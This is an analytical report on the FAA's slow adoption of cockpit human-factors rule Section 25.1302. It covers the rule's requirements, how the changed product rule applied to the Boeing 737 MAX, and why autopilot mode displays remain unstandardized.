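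Harmonization with European aviation law may well have added time to the 59 months of drafting, but nobody can say how much. Some indirect evidence comes from auditors at the US Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the FAA. In *The Department of Transportation's Rulemaking Process*, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2000) found that eight rules for which the FAA and the railroad regulator had used advisory committees took almost two years longer than rules written without one. The sample is small, and agencies may send their hardest subjects to committees. The figure also measures the effect of committees in general, including a railroad committee that had nothing to do with European aviation law.

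Europe is a more useful comparison after June 2004, because EASA and the FAA then had the same report and the same draft. EASA adopted the requirements within 39 months, so technical difficulty cannot explain why the FAA took 80 months just to propose them.

The obvious explanation is that EASA has a lighter procedure than the FAA. EASA publishes a proposal and takes comments, but its executive director can then adopt a certification specification by decision, without sending it through the European Union's lawmaking process. A specification is not formally law, but it binds a manufacturer once it is part of the certification basis for a particular airplane. Section 25.1302 is a federal regulation, so the FAA had to consider its costs and benefits and its effects on small businesses and trade, among other things, before issuing it.

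The FAA's procedure is heavier than EASA's, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. The FAA classed Section 25.1302 as "not significant," a term for rules that are neither costly nor controversial and raise no major new policy issue. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, such rules do not require review by the Secretary of Transportation's office or the White House budget office. The FAA also decided that Section 25.1302 did not need a full economic evaluation. It had followed the same procedure for the flight guidance rule, which it proposed 28 months after receiving the committee's work, about a third of the time it took to propose Section 25.1302. EASA was slower than the FAA on flight guidance, despite its lighter procedure.

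Harmonization probably slowed the drafting, but it later gave the FAA its main argument for the rule. The agency wrote that the rule would remove differences between American and European standards "without affecting current industry design practices." This made the rule easy to justify but gave the FAA little reason to hurry, since officials with a long list of unfinished rules are unlikely to start with one that leaves current designs unchanged.

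### A slow agency with more urgent rules

The FAA was slow with many rules. The most detailed evidence is in *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO studied 76 significant rules that the FAA had worked on in fiscal years 1995 to 2000, about 83 percent of the agency's workload of such rules. It took starting dates from the FAA's tracking system and publication dates from the Federal Register, surveyed 134 employees who had worked on the rules, and did case studies of some rules.

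The FAA completed 29 of the 76 rules in that period. The median time from the formal start to the final rule was about two and a half years, but six rules took ten years or more. The median was about 20 months from the start to the proposal, and about 15 months from the end of the comment period to the final rule. Four other federal agencies took roughly as long on that last step.

Section 25.1302 was slow even by these standards. The FAA took 25 months to finish it after comments closed, although Congress had set a limit of 16 months in 1996. GAO found that the FAA had met that limit for only 7 of 18 significant rules. The 80 months before the proposal were four times the median, but the comparison is inexact because GAO counts from when the FAA formally opens a rulemaking, and the working group's report may have sat for some time before that. Such waits were common. The FAA took at least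 five years to begin work on a third of the rules in the sample that the NTSB had recommended.

In one respect, Section 25.1302 should have been quicker than the rules in GAO's sample, because GAO counted only significant rules, which typically need more analysis and more layers of review.

In 1998 the FAA tried to speed up rulemaking by creating a steering committee of senior managers, writing a manual with target times and introducing a new tracking system. But the median time from start to final rule then rose by about eight months, and the number of significant rules it finished fell from 18 in the three years before the reforms to 11 in the three years after. The list of top-priority rules grew from 35 to 49 between February 1998 and March 2001, and managers kept moving staff from one project to another. Fewer than a fifth of the employees in GAO's survey thought the FAA had made the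 changes it needed.

The DOT Office of Inspector General examined 54 significant rules from across the department and found that, on average, each rule spent almost two years with nobody working on it. That was longer than agencies spent on drafting or on review. Sometimes managers had not decided whether to go ahead, and sometimes the rule was not a priority. A Coast Guard rule sat for almost a year and a half on the desk of one official who disagreed with it. By contrast, when a senior official at the highway agency made a rule on reflectors and lights for trailers a priority, the agency finished it in nine months. The 1996 report had called for an implementation team partly to supply this kind of push.

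The same audit describes a case that closely resembles Section 25.1302. The department issued an interim rule against smoking on airliners within three months of a new law, then took about ten years to replace it with a final rule. Officials told the auditors that the final version was not a priority because public comments supported it and the interim rule was already enforceable. Industry and pilots had likewise helped to draft Section 25.1302, and after 2007 manufacturers expected to meet its requirements in Europe anyway, so there was little pressure for a decision.

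The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Audit of DOT's Rulemaking Process and Tracking System* (2004) covers the year to June 2004, the month the working group delivered its report. According to the audit, the department was making progress, mainly because the Secretary and other senior officials were paying attention. Progress was greatest on very old rules and those with a deadline set by Congress. One FAA rule, on improved airliner seats, had been open since 1987.

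Agencies in the department still missed many of their own target dates. The auditors found 43 significant rules that had missed a target, and 34 of these were delayed inside the agencies. For nine of the 43, managers had moved staff to more urgent work.

The draft of Section 25.1302 was new in 2004, and Congress does not seem to have ordered the rule. The FAA cited only its general authority over aviation safety when it issued the rule. The draft therefore joined a queue in which senior officials were paying most attention to other kinds of rules.

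The FAA also had the flight guidance and alerting rules to finish, and it published its proposal for Section 25.1302 three months after it completed the second of them. That timing is consistent with the same few people handling all three rules in turn, and a shortage of human factors specialists would have made the wait longer. But the FAA has not confirmed this, and none of the audits lists Section 25.1302 as a rule that was left idle. The evidence that the rule had low priority is circumstantial, but this explanation fits the dates better than the alternatives do.

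Complaints about the FAA's pace continued until the rule appeared. In an April 2013 audit, about two weeks before the FAA published the rule, the inspector general criticized the agency for long delays to several other rules, many of which Congress had ordered. According to HeliHub (2013), the inspector general also acknowledged that air travel was in its safest period ever.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that standards for new technology were sometimes slow to appear and that regulators were sometimes reluctant to change existing policies. It blamed, among other things, risk aversion, slow coordination of documents and the difficulty of making a safety case for a change. The group based this finding on interviews and its own expertise. It also complained that the FAA demanded too much and that approvals of new equipment were "more burdensome than necessary." The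 finding is good evidence that the system was slow, but not that the FAA was especially slow about pilot error.

### What the FAA gained by going slowly

There is a case for the slow route. The 1996 team urged care because aviation was already very safe and a badly judged change could damage practices that worked. Committees take longer, but officials at the FAA and the railroad regulator told the DOT Office of Inspector General that committees settle disputes before an agency publishes a proposal, leaving less to revise afterwards. The officials thought some rules might have taken even longer without a committee.

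Section 25.1302 partly supports this. None of the six organizations that commented opposed it. Boeing welcomed the rule and had nothing specific to add, the pilots' union supported it, and Cessna complained about the burden but still called the rule's content "good and valuable." A rule that depends on judgment needs this kind of support, because officials and manufacturers have to agree on what counts as compliance for each new cockpit.

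The lack of opposition is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because by 2011 a manufacturer that defeated the American rule would still have had to meet the European one. The argument for careful consultation applies to the 59 months in which the working group reached agreement, but not to the 80 months that followed, when the text hardly changed. The FAA described the final requirements as identical to Europe's, which EASA had taken from the same 2004 report.

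The wait could still have been worthwhile if the FAA had used it to learn from Europe's experience or to prepare its own staff. But if Garmin was right, there was little European experience to learn from. Cessna thought the FAA needed a well-planned approach to human factors before it adopted the rule simply to match Europe, and the FAA replied that it was still defining its specialists' roles.

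## What does the 2013 rule require, and which airplanes does it cover?

Section 25.1302 applies to the equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the airplane. A manufacturer must show that qualified pilots, trained on that equipment, can safely perform every task associated with its intended function. This applies to each item alone and to the items in combination, because two displays that are clear separately may contradict each other when used together. The section fills less than a page, and the FAA had not amended it by August 2026.

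### The four paragraphs

Paragraph (a) requires a cockpit to have the controls and information that the crew needs to do those tasks. Cessna feared that it would have to describe every function of a flight management computer in the airplane's flight manual. The FAA answered that a major purpose of the rule was to put the necessary information in the equipment rather than in the manual.

Under paragraph (b), controls and information must be clear, unambiguous and suitably precise for the task. Pilots must be able to reach and use them in a way that fits the urgency, frequency and length of the task, so a control needed urgently should not sit several menus deep. Where safety depends on it, pilots must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had. The FAA's advisory circular, issued with the rule, defines clear information as information that pilots can read correctly and understand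 in the context of their tasks. By that definition, a legible VNAV SPD is not clear if pilots do not realize that the airplane may now miss its altitude restriction.

Paragraph (c) comes closest to addressing the complaints of 1996. Equipment behavior that matters to the crew's work must be "predictable and unambiguous," and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The FAA explains that pilots must be able to know what the system is doing and why, and what it will do in foreseeable circumstances, though they don't need to know the software. Paragraph (c) doesn't cover what the FAA calls automatic systems, which need little or no human interaction. The FAA's examples are engine computers and yaw dampers, which suppress side-to-side swings of the nose.

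Paragraph (d) is based on the assumption that even well-trained pilots using well-designed equipment will make mistakes. The equipment must therefore help them manage reasonably expected errors in service "to the extent practicable." The FAA accepts designs that help pilots notice an error and recover from it, make its effects obvious while still allowing a safe flight and landing, discourage it with a switch guard or a request for confirmation, or block its effects through system logic. The "practicable" limit concerns operations as well as cost, since too many guards on an engine's shutdown control could keep a crew from shutting the engine down in time.

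The paragraph covers deliberate decisions if they are made in good faith. For example, if a crew ignores a valid alert because they think it is a nuisance alert, the FAA treats that as an error that the design must help them manage. Cessna and Mitsubishi objected to this example, but the FAA kept it, arguing that a design with frequent nuisance alerts can lead crews to make this mistake. The paragraph does not cover errors of skill in flying by hand, which older rules address, or errors that result from malice, recklessness or violence.

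The rule specifies what pilots must be able to do, and the manufacturer chooses how to make that possible. None of the four paragraphs prescribes a display, a color or a maximum number of modes. Such a rule can cover cursors and on-screen menus, which the older rules on levers and knobs did not. The drawback is that an official cannot check compliance by looking for a particular light in a particular place.

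The FAA also acknowledged in the circular that design features known to contribute to error had been accepted in the past because training or procedures would reduce the risk, and that this approach was "often inappropriate." The A320's descent controls had been approved before the Strasbourg crash on similar reasoning about what crews would notice.

Even so, the rule assumes pilots are trained and does not require a design to make up for poor training. Cessna pointed out that a manufacturer nearly always seeks approval before a training program exists, so it has to guess what the training will cover. The FAA replied that the manufacturer need only document novel, complex or highly integrated features, and any new assumptions that could affect training time or procedures. Cessna also said that pilots understand the same equipment differently depending on what they flew before. The FAA said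 it had not intended the rule to address that directly.

### How a manufacturer could show that a mode change complies

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a new airliner whose autopilot will change modes indirectly, as in the descent with an unexpected tailwind. The FAA's circular describes one acceptable way to show that this behavior meets the rule.

The manufacturer begins by stating the intended function and the crew's tasks in specific terms. A claim that a display will "enhance situation awareness" needs further explanation, because many displays do that in different ways. Here the manufacturer might write that the function guides the airplane down to an altitude restriction but gives priority to the speed limit. The crew's tasks would then include noticing the change of mode, judging whether the airplane will still meet the restriction, and adding drag or calling air traffic control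 if it will not. The FAA suggests asking what decisions the designers expect pilots to make from the system's information, and what other information they assume pilots will combine with it. For this descent, the answers would show whether a pilot has to look elsewhere to work out the consequences of a short label.

Next the manufacturer rates the feature for novelty, complexity and integration. A feature is novel if it introduces new technology, new procedures or a new way of interacting with a system, or if it changes the crew's responsibilities. Complexity refers to what the pilot has to deal with, such as the number of items on a display or a knob with several modes. Integration is how much systems depend on one another. The mode change would probably rate low on novelty, since airliners have behaved this way for decades, but high on integration, because it involves the autopilot, the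 autothrottle and the flight management computer. Features with higher ratings need more rigorous evidence, and the manufacturer should agree with the FAA on which features need extra scrutiny.

The manufacturer then lists the rules that apply. The flight guidance rule of 2006 requires an indication of the reversion. Paragraph (c) of Section 25.1302 requires the change to be predictable and to leave the crew able to intervene. Paragraph (b) is a weaker basis, because it requires awareness of the effects of the crew's own actions, and a tailwind is not one. The FAA still cites paragraph (b) in its advisory circular when it recommends enough annunciation to make pilots aware of uncommanded mode changes. An advisory circular cannot add to a rule, so a manufacturer could dispute the point, but it would still have to satisfy paragraph (c).

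The FAA recommends a simple design that continuously displays the current mode. Displays should also let pilots recognize what the system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. Pilots asked the 1996 team nearly the same questions. A manufacturer could address them with, for example, a side view of the descent that shows the predicted path passing above the restriction.

The manufacturer can choose among five kinds of evidence or combine them.

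| Evidence | What the manufacturer provides | What it could show about the mode change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system that already has approval | Pilots of the earlier airplane coped with the same change |
| Design description | Drawings, a written description or a design philosophy | Where the new mode appears and how it looks |
| Analysis | A systematic study that needs no pilots at the controls | Which errors could follow the change, and how pilots could detect them |
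| Evaluation | A trial in a mock-up, simulator or airplane, generally with no FAA official present | Whether pilots notice and understand the change |
| Test | A trial on equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | Whether they still do so with the final equipment |

A statement of similarity takes the least work, but it resembles the argument from precedent that the 1996 team often heard, so the FAA attached conditions. The earlier system must either not have contributed to errors or have let crews manage them. The manufacturer must also consider the cockpit as a whole, because two features that worked on separate airplanes may be incompatible in the same cockpit.

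A manufacturer that copied the existing descent logic would struggle to meet the condition about errors, because pilots have reported that it surprised them. The FAA's definition of a reasonably expected error includes any error that crews have already made with comparable equipment. But the FAA typically asks for less detail about features it has approved before, so it could scrutinize a familiar but confusing mode change less than a new and clear one.

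The best evidence would probably come from a simulator trial like Johnson and Pritchett's. Airline pilots would fly an ordinary descent, with the usual radio calls and checklists, and the tailwind would arrive without warning. Observers would record whether the pilots noticed the new mode, whether they realized they might miss the restriction, and how long they took to act. The manufacturer would need to decide who should take part, how much training they need and how realistic the simulator must be.

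However, the FAA sets no pass mark. It considers a limit on the frequency of errors unfeasible in such trials, and it says that no validated method can reliably predict how likely an error is. A scenario that produces no errors may have been too easy, and any errors may be due to the design, the procedures, too little training or an unrealistically hard scenario. If four crews out of twelve missed the mode change, neither the rule nor the circular would settle whether the design fails, so whoever reviewed the design for the FAA would have to judge.

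### The pilots' request for active involvement

The Air Line Pilots Association supported the rule but wanted it to go further. It asked the FAA to promote designs in which the crew takes an active part in controlling the airplane and its systems, rather than only monitoring them. The association argued that pilots who take part understand the situation better, detect failures sooner and intervene faster.

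The FAA refused to require active involvement for all systems because this could impose a significant workload, though it accepted that such involvement might be desirable for some. It agreed with the union that the goal was a design that enables the crew to understand the situation, detect failures and decide in time whether to intervene.

The workload objection is sound for many systems, such as cabin pressure, which pilots shouldn't have to adjust by hand throughout a flight. It is much weaker for the tailwind descent, in which the pilots have little to do. The FAA could have required active involvement in a few functions, such as control of the flight path, but it did not discuss this option in its reply. The final rule requires manufacturers to make effective monitoring possible, but not to give pilots a task that would keep their attention on the automation.

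### When a changed design may keep older rules

Section 25.1302 applies to manufacturers seeking approval for a design and does not require airlines to modify the airplanes they already fly. An all-new airliner must meet it in full if the manufacturer applied for a type certificate after the rule took effect in July 2013.

Many "new" airliners, however, are changed versions of old ones. Section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, known as the changed product rule, governs these. It starts from the principle that a changed design should meet current rules, but it allows a manufacturer to use an older version of a rule in any of these circumstances:

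- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area, system or component that the rule concerns.
- Meeting the newer version would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the newer version would be impractical, which means that the cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit.

The FAA indicated that minor cockpit changes are not significant and do not trigger Section 25.1302. Significant changes require an updated certification basis.

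Garmin's comment that few all-new airplanes had gone through certification since 2006 was therefore relevant to the rule's coverage as well as its cost. Garmin added that companies that modify existing designs often do not have to meet the latest rules. Under the draft circular, Section 25.1302 could also apply to modifications by companies other than the original manufacturer, but the FAA answered that Section 21.101 would determine which changes had to comply.

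The reach of the new rule thus depended on an older one, and largely on how manufacturers and officials classified each change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-documented test of this arrangement. Two crashed shortly after takeoff, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA then asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how the agency had approved the flight control system. A former NTSB chairman led the team, which had members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

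According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing applied for approval of the first 737 MAX, the 737-8, on 30 June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017 as an amendment to the 737's existing type certificate. The original 737 dates from 1967. The current alerting rule, Section 25.1322, had been in effect for almost 18 months when Boeing applied, so it covered the MAX unless Boeing qualified for an exception. Section 25.1302 took effect a year after the application, so it did not bind Boeing automatically.

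The official records are hard to reconcile on whether the 737-8's certification basis included Section 25.1302. JATR found that the FAA's data sheet for the airplane listed exceptions for about 40 regulations but none for Section 25.1302, which implied that the rule applied to the whole airplane. EASA's data sheet, *Boeing 737* (2025), gives the FAA's basis for the 737-8 as Part 25 up to Amendment 137, plus Amendment 141. That omits Amendment 138, which created Section 25.1302.

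Both records could be correct. JATR noted that Boeing chose to comply with certain amendments that took effect after it applied, and EASA's summary allows for modifications that the FAA recorded in a separate paper. Boeing may therefore have accepted Section 25.1302 voluntarily, although neither document states this outright. For the 737-8200, a later version with more seats, EASA's summary shows an FAA certification basis that covers the amendments through 141 without a gap.

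JATR found that, in practice, the rule applied only partly to the 737 MAX. The team considered full compliance impossible because the airplane's alerting system did not fully meet the current Section 25.1322, and the two rules depend on each other.

How the rule on alerts applied to the MAX is clearer, although JATR needed considerable background knowledge to work it out from the data sheet. The MAX met the current provisions on alert content, warnings, priorities and the use of color. Boeing met the provisions on cautions and on silencing alerts as additional conditions. JATR's list omits three parts of the 2010 rule: the advisory level of alert, the requirement that warnings and cautions reach pilots through at least two senses, and the requirement to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts. EASA likewise allowed all the MAX versions on its data sheet to use an older European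 standard for alerts.

Boeing had argued for its exceptions because the MAX was similar to the previous 737 and differences between the two might confuse pilots. It assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the earlier model. A pilot who flies both airplanes does benefit if they work alike, but JATR found the assumption unwarranted. Air Canada, for example, bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone directly to the MAX. A manufacturer could also repeat Boeing's argument for every new version of an airplane by pointing to the one before it.

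The MAX also had a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to Section 25.1302, and JATR found that nobody had assessed it against the rule. Nobody had marked it for extra human factors scrutiny either, so its design had no human factors tests.

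JATR did not explain why Boeing left MCAS out. Boeing may have done so because the FAA excluded automatic systems from paragraph (c), and MCAS was supposed to work without the pilots' involvement. If so, the exclusion has a serious weakness, because a system that normally needs no attention from pilots may need a great deal when it fails. Boeing was relying on the crew to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake.

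The limit to changed areas also excluded the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. But the sensors did affect MCAS, which used their data, and on the preliminary evidence both crashes involved an interaction between the two. Members of the team recommended extending the certification process to areas that affect a change. They also wanted the FAA to assume that a change affects the whole airplane, including the crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

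JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the regulations and guidance then in force when they settled the certification basis. It also found that key terms such as "affect" lacked clear definitions and that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply Section 21.101. The FAA's guidance on what counts as a "substantial" change, one big enough to require a new type certificate, covered large structural changes but not changes to software or the crew's role. A manufacturer could therefore change what pilots had to supervise without reaching that threshold.

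### What Congress changed in 2020 and 2022

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 27 December 2022, the act barred the FAA from issuing a type certificate for an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished among warnings, cautions and advisories, and helped the crew set priorities and respond to failures. A manufacturer could no longer avoid those features by arguing that the airplane was a version of an old design. The act also directed the FAA to work with other authorities to improve the approval of changed designs.

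Boeing had not obtained approval for two more versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and the 737-10, when the deadline arrived. In late December 2022 Congress exempted both from the general standard, along with any other airplane whose manufacturer had applied for approval before the 2020 act became law. It instead required two safety improvements across the MAX family, eventually including airplanes already in service. One was an additional source of data on the angle of the wing to the air. The other was a way for pilots to shut off false stall warnings and overspeed alerts, which addresses part of the nuisance alert problem that the exception had left open.

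Neither change would do much for the tailwind descent, which need not trigger an alert at all.

The JATR team also wanted the FAA to revise the circular on Section 25.1302 to settle whether a manufacturer may apply the rule only to the changed parts of a cockpit. The team thought the rule concerns the whole cockpit. The human factors group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) made recommendations on twelve topics, including the circular and the changed product rule.

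The FAA chartered a committee on Section 21.101 in April 2024. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026) made 14 recommendations in December 2024 and issued an addendum in July 2026. Its working groups dealt with several matters that JATR had criticized, including the definition of an affected area, the exception for impractical changes and how the FAA records a certification basis.

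## Which recommendations were not carried out, and why are mode displays still not standardized?

By September 2013 the FAA and the industry had fully carried out fewer than a third of the 51 recommendations from 1996. An appendix to the 2013 report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group gives the status of each one, usually in a sentence or two. Most of the rest had been partly carried out. Three had seen essentially no progress, including the recommendation to standardize mode names, displays and controls.

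### The status of the 51 recommendations

The group did not sort its entries into categories, so the table below sorts them by the following rules, though a few entries are borderline. A recommendation counts as completed if the group called it complete, or named a finished measure that answered it, and mentioned no shortfall. It counts as partly done if the group reported some activity but called it limited or unfinished, or left out part of the request. "Ad hoc" is the group's own term. "Not addressed" means the group reported no real action, and "unknown" includes one recommendation whose status the group did not give.

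| Status in 2013 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 10 | Review all airliner autopilots; update the autopilot rule |
| Completed, judging only by the publication of Section 25.1302 | 5 | Evaluate cockpits for design-induced error |
| Partly done | 28 | Require airlines to teach pilots about mode hazards |
| Ad hoc | 3 | Teach air traffic controllers what automated airplanes can and cannot do |
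| Not addressed | 3 | Encourage standard mode names and control panels |
| Unknown | 2 | Educate airlines' safety and training managers about human factors |

The second row is the most doubtful. The group cited the publication of Section 25.1302 and its guidance in seven entries, and in five of them it cited nothing else. Two of those five, Criteria-1 and Processes-2, were recommendations for a rule of this kind, but the other three were for something else. In Culture-2, for instance, the 1996 team wanted simpler cockpit messages, training, manuals and procedures for pilots whose first language is not English. Section 25.1302 covers installed equipment, so it can help with the messages but not with training.

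Publication also shows very little about results. The American rule had been in effect for about ten weeks when the group delivered its report. The group warned that the rule "may or may not be applied" to a modified cockpit, depending on the changed product rule. The group also carried all five of these recommendations over into new ones, so it evidently did not think the rule had settled them. Excluding those five, the FAA and the industry had completed ten of the 51.

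All four recommendations that the FAA should *require* something of airlines are in the partly done row. In one of them, the 1996 team wanted manuals and training programs to explain when pilots should engage or disconnect the autopilot, and when it would change modes by itself. The only action the group listed was an airline trade association's paper containing a model training program. For the recommendation on teaching mode hazards, the group listed the same paper and some material in an advisory circular, and called the paper a first step. These actions were mostly voluntary guidance, although the team had asked for binding requirements.

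The group's table weakens one of the four recommendations. In 1996 the FAA team wrote that the agency "should require operators to increase" pilots' understanding of situation awareness, which includes mode awareness. The 2013 table changes this to "should take action to increase", which is easier to satisfy. The original wording appears a few pages later in the same appendix.

Some of these entries are now out of date. Later in 2013, for example, the FAA published a rule on pilot training meant to improve monitoring and manual flying, although airlines did not have to comply until 2019.

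### The missing part of Criteria-4

The 1996 team asked the FAA to revise three rules in Criteria-4. The group reported that the FAA had finished the new rule on alerts and had merged the rule on flight directors into the flight guidance rule. The group did not mention the third, Section 121.703, under which airlines report mechanical problems to the FAA. The team had wanted these reports to include significant failures and anomalies of cockpit automation that made it harder to control the flight path safely. An advisory committee was already working on the subject in 1996, and the team wanted the FAA to support that work.

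Anyone who read only the status column would think Criteria-4 was complete, although the omission does not prove that the FAA did nothing. The table above lists it as partly done.

The missing part matters because the other sources of data are mostly voluntary. By 2013 airlines had much more information than in 1996, including flight recorder data, pilots' reports and notes from cockpit observers. But pilots choose whether to file reports, and some airlines had refused to share theirs with the group for fear of lawsuits. A mandatory report would have given the FAA a steadier supply of cases. It might still have missed many mode surprises, since an airline could reasonably decide that an autopilot had not failed if it changed modes as designed.

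### Who judged the progress

Some members of the group were assessing the response to their own advice. Kathy Abbott co-chaired both the 1996 team and the 2013 group, and by 2013 she worked for the FAA, which was responsible for most of the recommendations. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two of the three academics who advised the 1996 team, were also in the 34-member group. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) credited their time on the FAA team with helping them see what their research meant for investment in safety. Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier, Embraer and Honeywell also had people in the group.

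These members already knew what the recommendations meant, which an outside auditor would have had to learn. Their interests probably differed, since an FAA employee has some reason to report progress and a researcher who worked on a recommendation has some reason to say that the problem remains. Entries such as "Unknown" suggest that the group was not trying to flatter the agency. A bigger problem is that the group gave almost no evidence for its entries. For instance, it reported that "various activities" had dealt with how often long-haul pilots practice landings, but it didn't say what the activities were or whether they worked.

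### A request to encourage

The recommendation on standardization, SA-6, was weak from the start. In 1996 the FAA team advised the agency to "encourage standardization, as appropriate" in four areas. These were the go-around and autothrottle disconnect switches, the panels for selecting modes, the modes and their names and symbols, and how pilots enter data into the flight management computer. The team suggested that the FAA support industry committees, look for incentives, and possibly find ways to discourage needless differences. It added that readers might treat SA-6 as a request for consistency rather than rigid standardization.

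Manufacturers were free to ignore the request, and the FAA could meet it by supporting the relevant committees, which is roughly what it did. In 2013 the group wrote that support for committees at SAE, an engineering standards body, was continuing, but that standardization "isn't really being addressed for transport airplanes." The one attempt at common guidance it cited, by a manufacturers' association, was for general aviation, which does not include the airlines.

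### One descent in two cockpits

Suppose air traffic control clears an airliner to a lower altitude and sets no restrictions on the way down. A simple way to comply is to reduce the engines to idle and let the autopilot raise or lower the nose to hold a chosen speed. Airbus and Boeing both provide a mode for this.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the mode | Open descent | Flight level change |
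| Label on the display | OP DES | MCP SPD on the 737 |
| Panel where pilots select it | Flight control unit | Mode control panel |
| How the autopilot holds speed | It moves the nose | It moves the nose |
| Engine thrust | Idle | Idle |
| Thrust levers | Stay still when automatic thrust changes | Move when automatic thrust changes |
| To add thrust by hand | Disconnect the automatic thrust first | Move the levers |

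The airplane does much the same thing in both columns, as the FAA team found in 1996, but the pilot sees and feels different things. The names differ even within one manufacturer, since some other Airbus models also used "flight level change". On the 737, the label refers to the speed the pilot has set on the mode control panel, not to a descent.

The evidence for the 737 label and the last row is weak. It comes from pseudonymous posts on PPRuNe, an online forum for pilots (Commander Taco, AerocatS2A et al., 2020). One poster wrote that the two modes did not differ. Another replied that a Boeing autothrottle goes into a hold state during the descent, so the pilot can adjust thrust by hand, whereas an Airbus pilot must first disconnect the automatic thrust. This second poster had Boeing manuals but had not flown a Boeing. A third agreed and added that the 737 uses a different label for the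 hold state. If the second and third posters are right, a pilot who moves from a Boeing to an A320 and pushes the levers slightly forward to soften the descent will not get the expected result.

The displays also differ in layout. The FAA team found that the Boeing 747-400 showed its current modes in three fields across the top of the main flight display. Other airplanes used four or five fields, and some put the information in the lower corners. Some manufacturers grouped the modes by what they controlled, such as the airplane's speed or its vertical path, while others grouped them by autothrottle, pitch and heading. A box around a label meant different things on different airplanes.

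Common labels would not fix all of this, because modes that serve the same purpose may also behave differently. When a route has two successive altitude restrictions, for example, one airplane descends in a straight line between them, while another stays at the first altitude until it can descend to the second at idle. The team found such differences even between models from the same manufacturer. If both airplanes used the same label, a pilot who changed types might be more confident in the mistaken belief that the mode would behave the same way. A useful standard would have to cover what a mode does as well as its name, which would mean changing the software that flies the airplane.

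### Would standard displays make flying safer?

The main safety argument for standardization is that it reduces negative transfer, in which a habit that is right for one machine causes a mistake on another. Pilots with time to think can remember which airplane they are in, but in an emergency the older habit may come first. The 1996 team noted this risk, which is a good reason to standardize switches as well as labels. The go-around switch, for example, which the Nagoya crew triggered by accident, was in different places on different airplanes.

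Pilots can encounter these differences even within one airline. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that some airlines had several combinations of flight management computer and software on the same type of airplane, so a crew might use different versions on successive flights. Some airlines responded by making their fleets uniform, while others kept separate crews for the airplanes that differed.

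Training cost is the other main argument for standardization. Airlines told the group that some pilots needed extra training when familiar functions worked differently on a new airplane. Airlines that often moved pilots between models raised this frequently. Part of the industry also wanted more similar cockpits because pilots were moving more often between major airlines, regional airlines and business jets.

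Inconsistent naming contributed to a crash in December 1995, when an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into high ground near Cali, Colombia, after its crew lost track of where they were. According to Learmount, the flight management computer identified navigation beacons by a different convention from the one on the pilots' charts. A pilot entered what he thought was the identifier of a beacon on the approach, but the computer matched it to another beacon, about 120 degrees off the airplane's heading, and the autopilot turned toward that one. The crew also failed to stop the turn, so the naming was only part of the cause, and it concerned beacons rather than modes.

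It is unclear how much safety a common mode display would add, though the argument from habit is plausible. The group based Finding 15, on standardization, on interviews and its members' expertise. For its finding on mode confusion, it also used accident reports, incident reports and observations of normal flights. The group wrote that pilots made more errors when they used several versions of the same function, but it gave no rate. In 1996 the FAA team had also found the safety effects of these differences hard to determine.

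### Why manufacturers keep their own designs

The most obvious obstacle is the existing fleet. Many airliners fly for decades, and in Finding 15 the group judged that comprehensive changes to standardize existing equipment "may not be realistic." Some older equipment had no practical upgrade path and was expensive to replace. The 1996 team had heard that the cost of developing and checking new software was a major reason for not changing the general design of flight management computers.

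A standard for new airplanes only would avoid the retrofit cost, but for many years pilots would move between old cockpits with the old names and new cockpits with the standard ones. Negative transfer might increase during those years before it declined.

Airlines also want a different kind of standardization from the one in SA-6. They sometimes encouraged manufacturers to make a new model resemble the previous one, because this reduced training and could spare pilots a separate qualification. Boeing made a related argument for the exceptions it obtained on the 737 MAX. But the more closely a new Boeing matches older Boeings, the longer Boeing and Airbus airplanes stay different from each other. An airline that flies only one manufacturer's airplanes gains a lot from similarity among that manufacturer's models and very little from similarity between manufacturers.

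This conflict probably explains more of the failure to standardize than the fear that standardization would freeze technology, though both the 1996 team and the 2013 group stressed that fear. The fear is partly justified, because many differences between cockpits come from improvements, such as an automated checklist or a better warning of high ground. The 1996 team gave the example of disabling the automatic brakes on some airplanes because others do not have them. But it is hard to see how standardizing the names of modes, such as "open descent," would hold back innovation.

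Designers described similar pressures in the 1990s. Some told Woods and Sarter that they had wanted to go further but had to stay compatible with the previous design, use a supplier's standard product or control costs. Others said they had only provided what the customer asked for. These pressures push a manufacturer to follow its own past designs and its customers' requests rather than match a competitor's cockpit.

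The design rules do not encourage manufacturers to standardize mode displays. Under Section 25.1302, a manufacturer must show that its cockpit is clear and predictable to pilots who have trained on it, and Airbus and Boeing can both do that while using different names for the same mode. Cessna raised a version of this problem in its comments on the rule. In response, the FAA left negative transfer, in which habits learned in one cockpit cause errors in another, mostly to training.

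### What the 2013 group recommended

In Recommendation 2, on mode awareness, the group called for training first, and for fewer and simpler modes later. It explained that, with few exceptions, modes had not become less complex since 1996. It did not say who should simplify them or by when.

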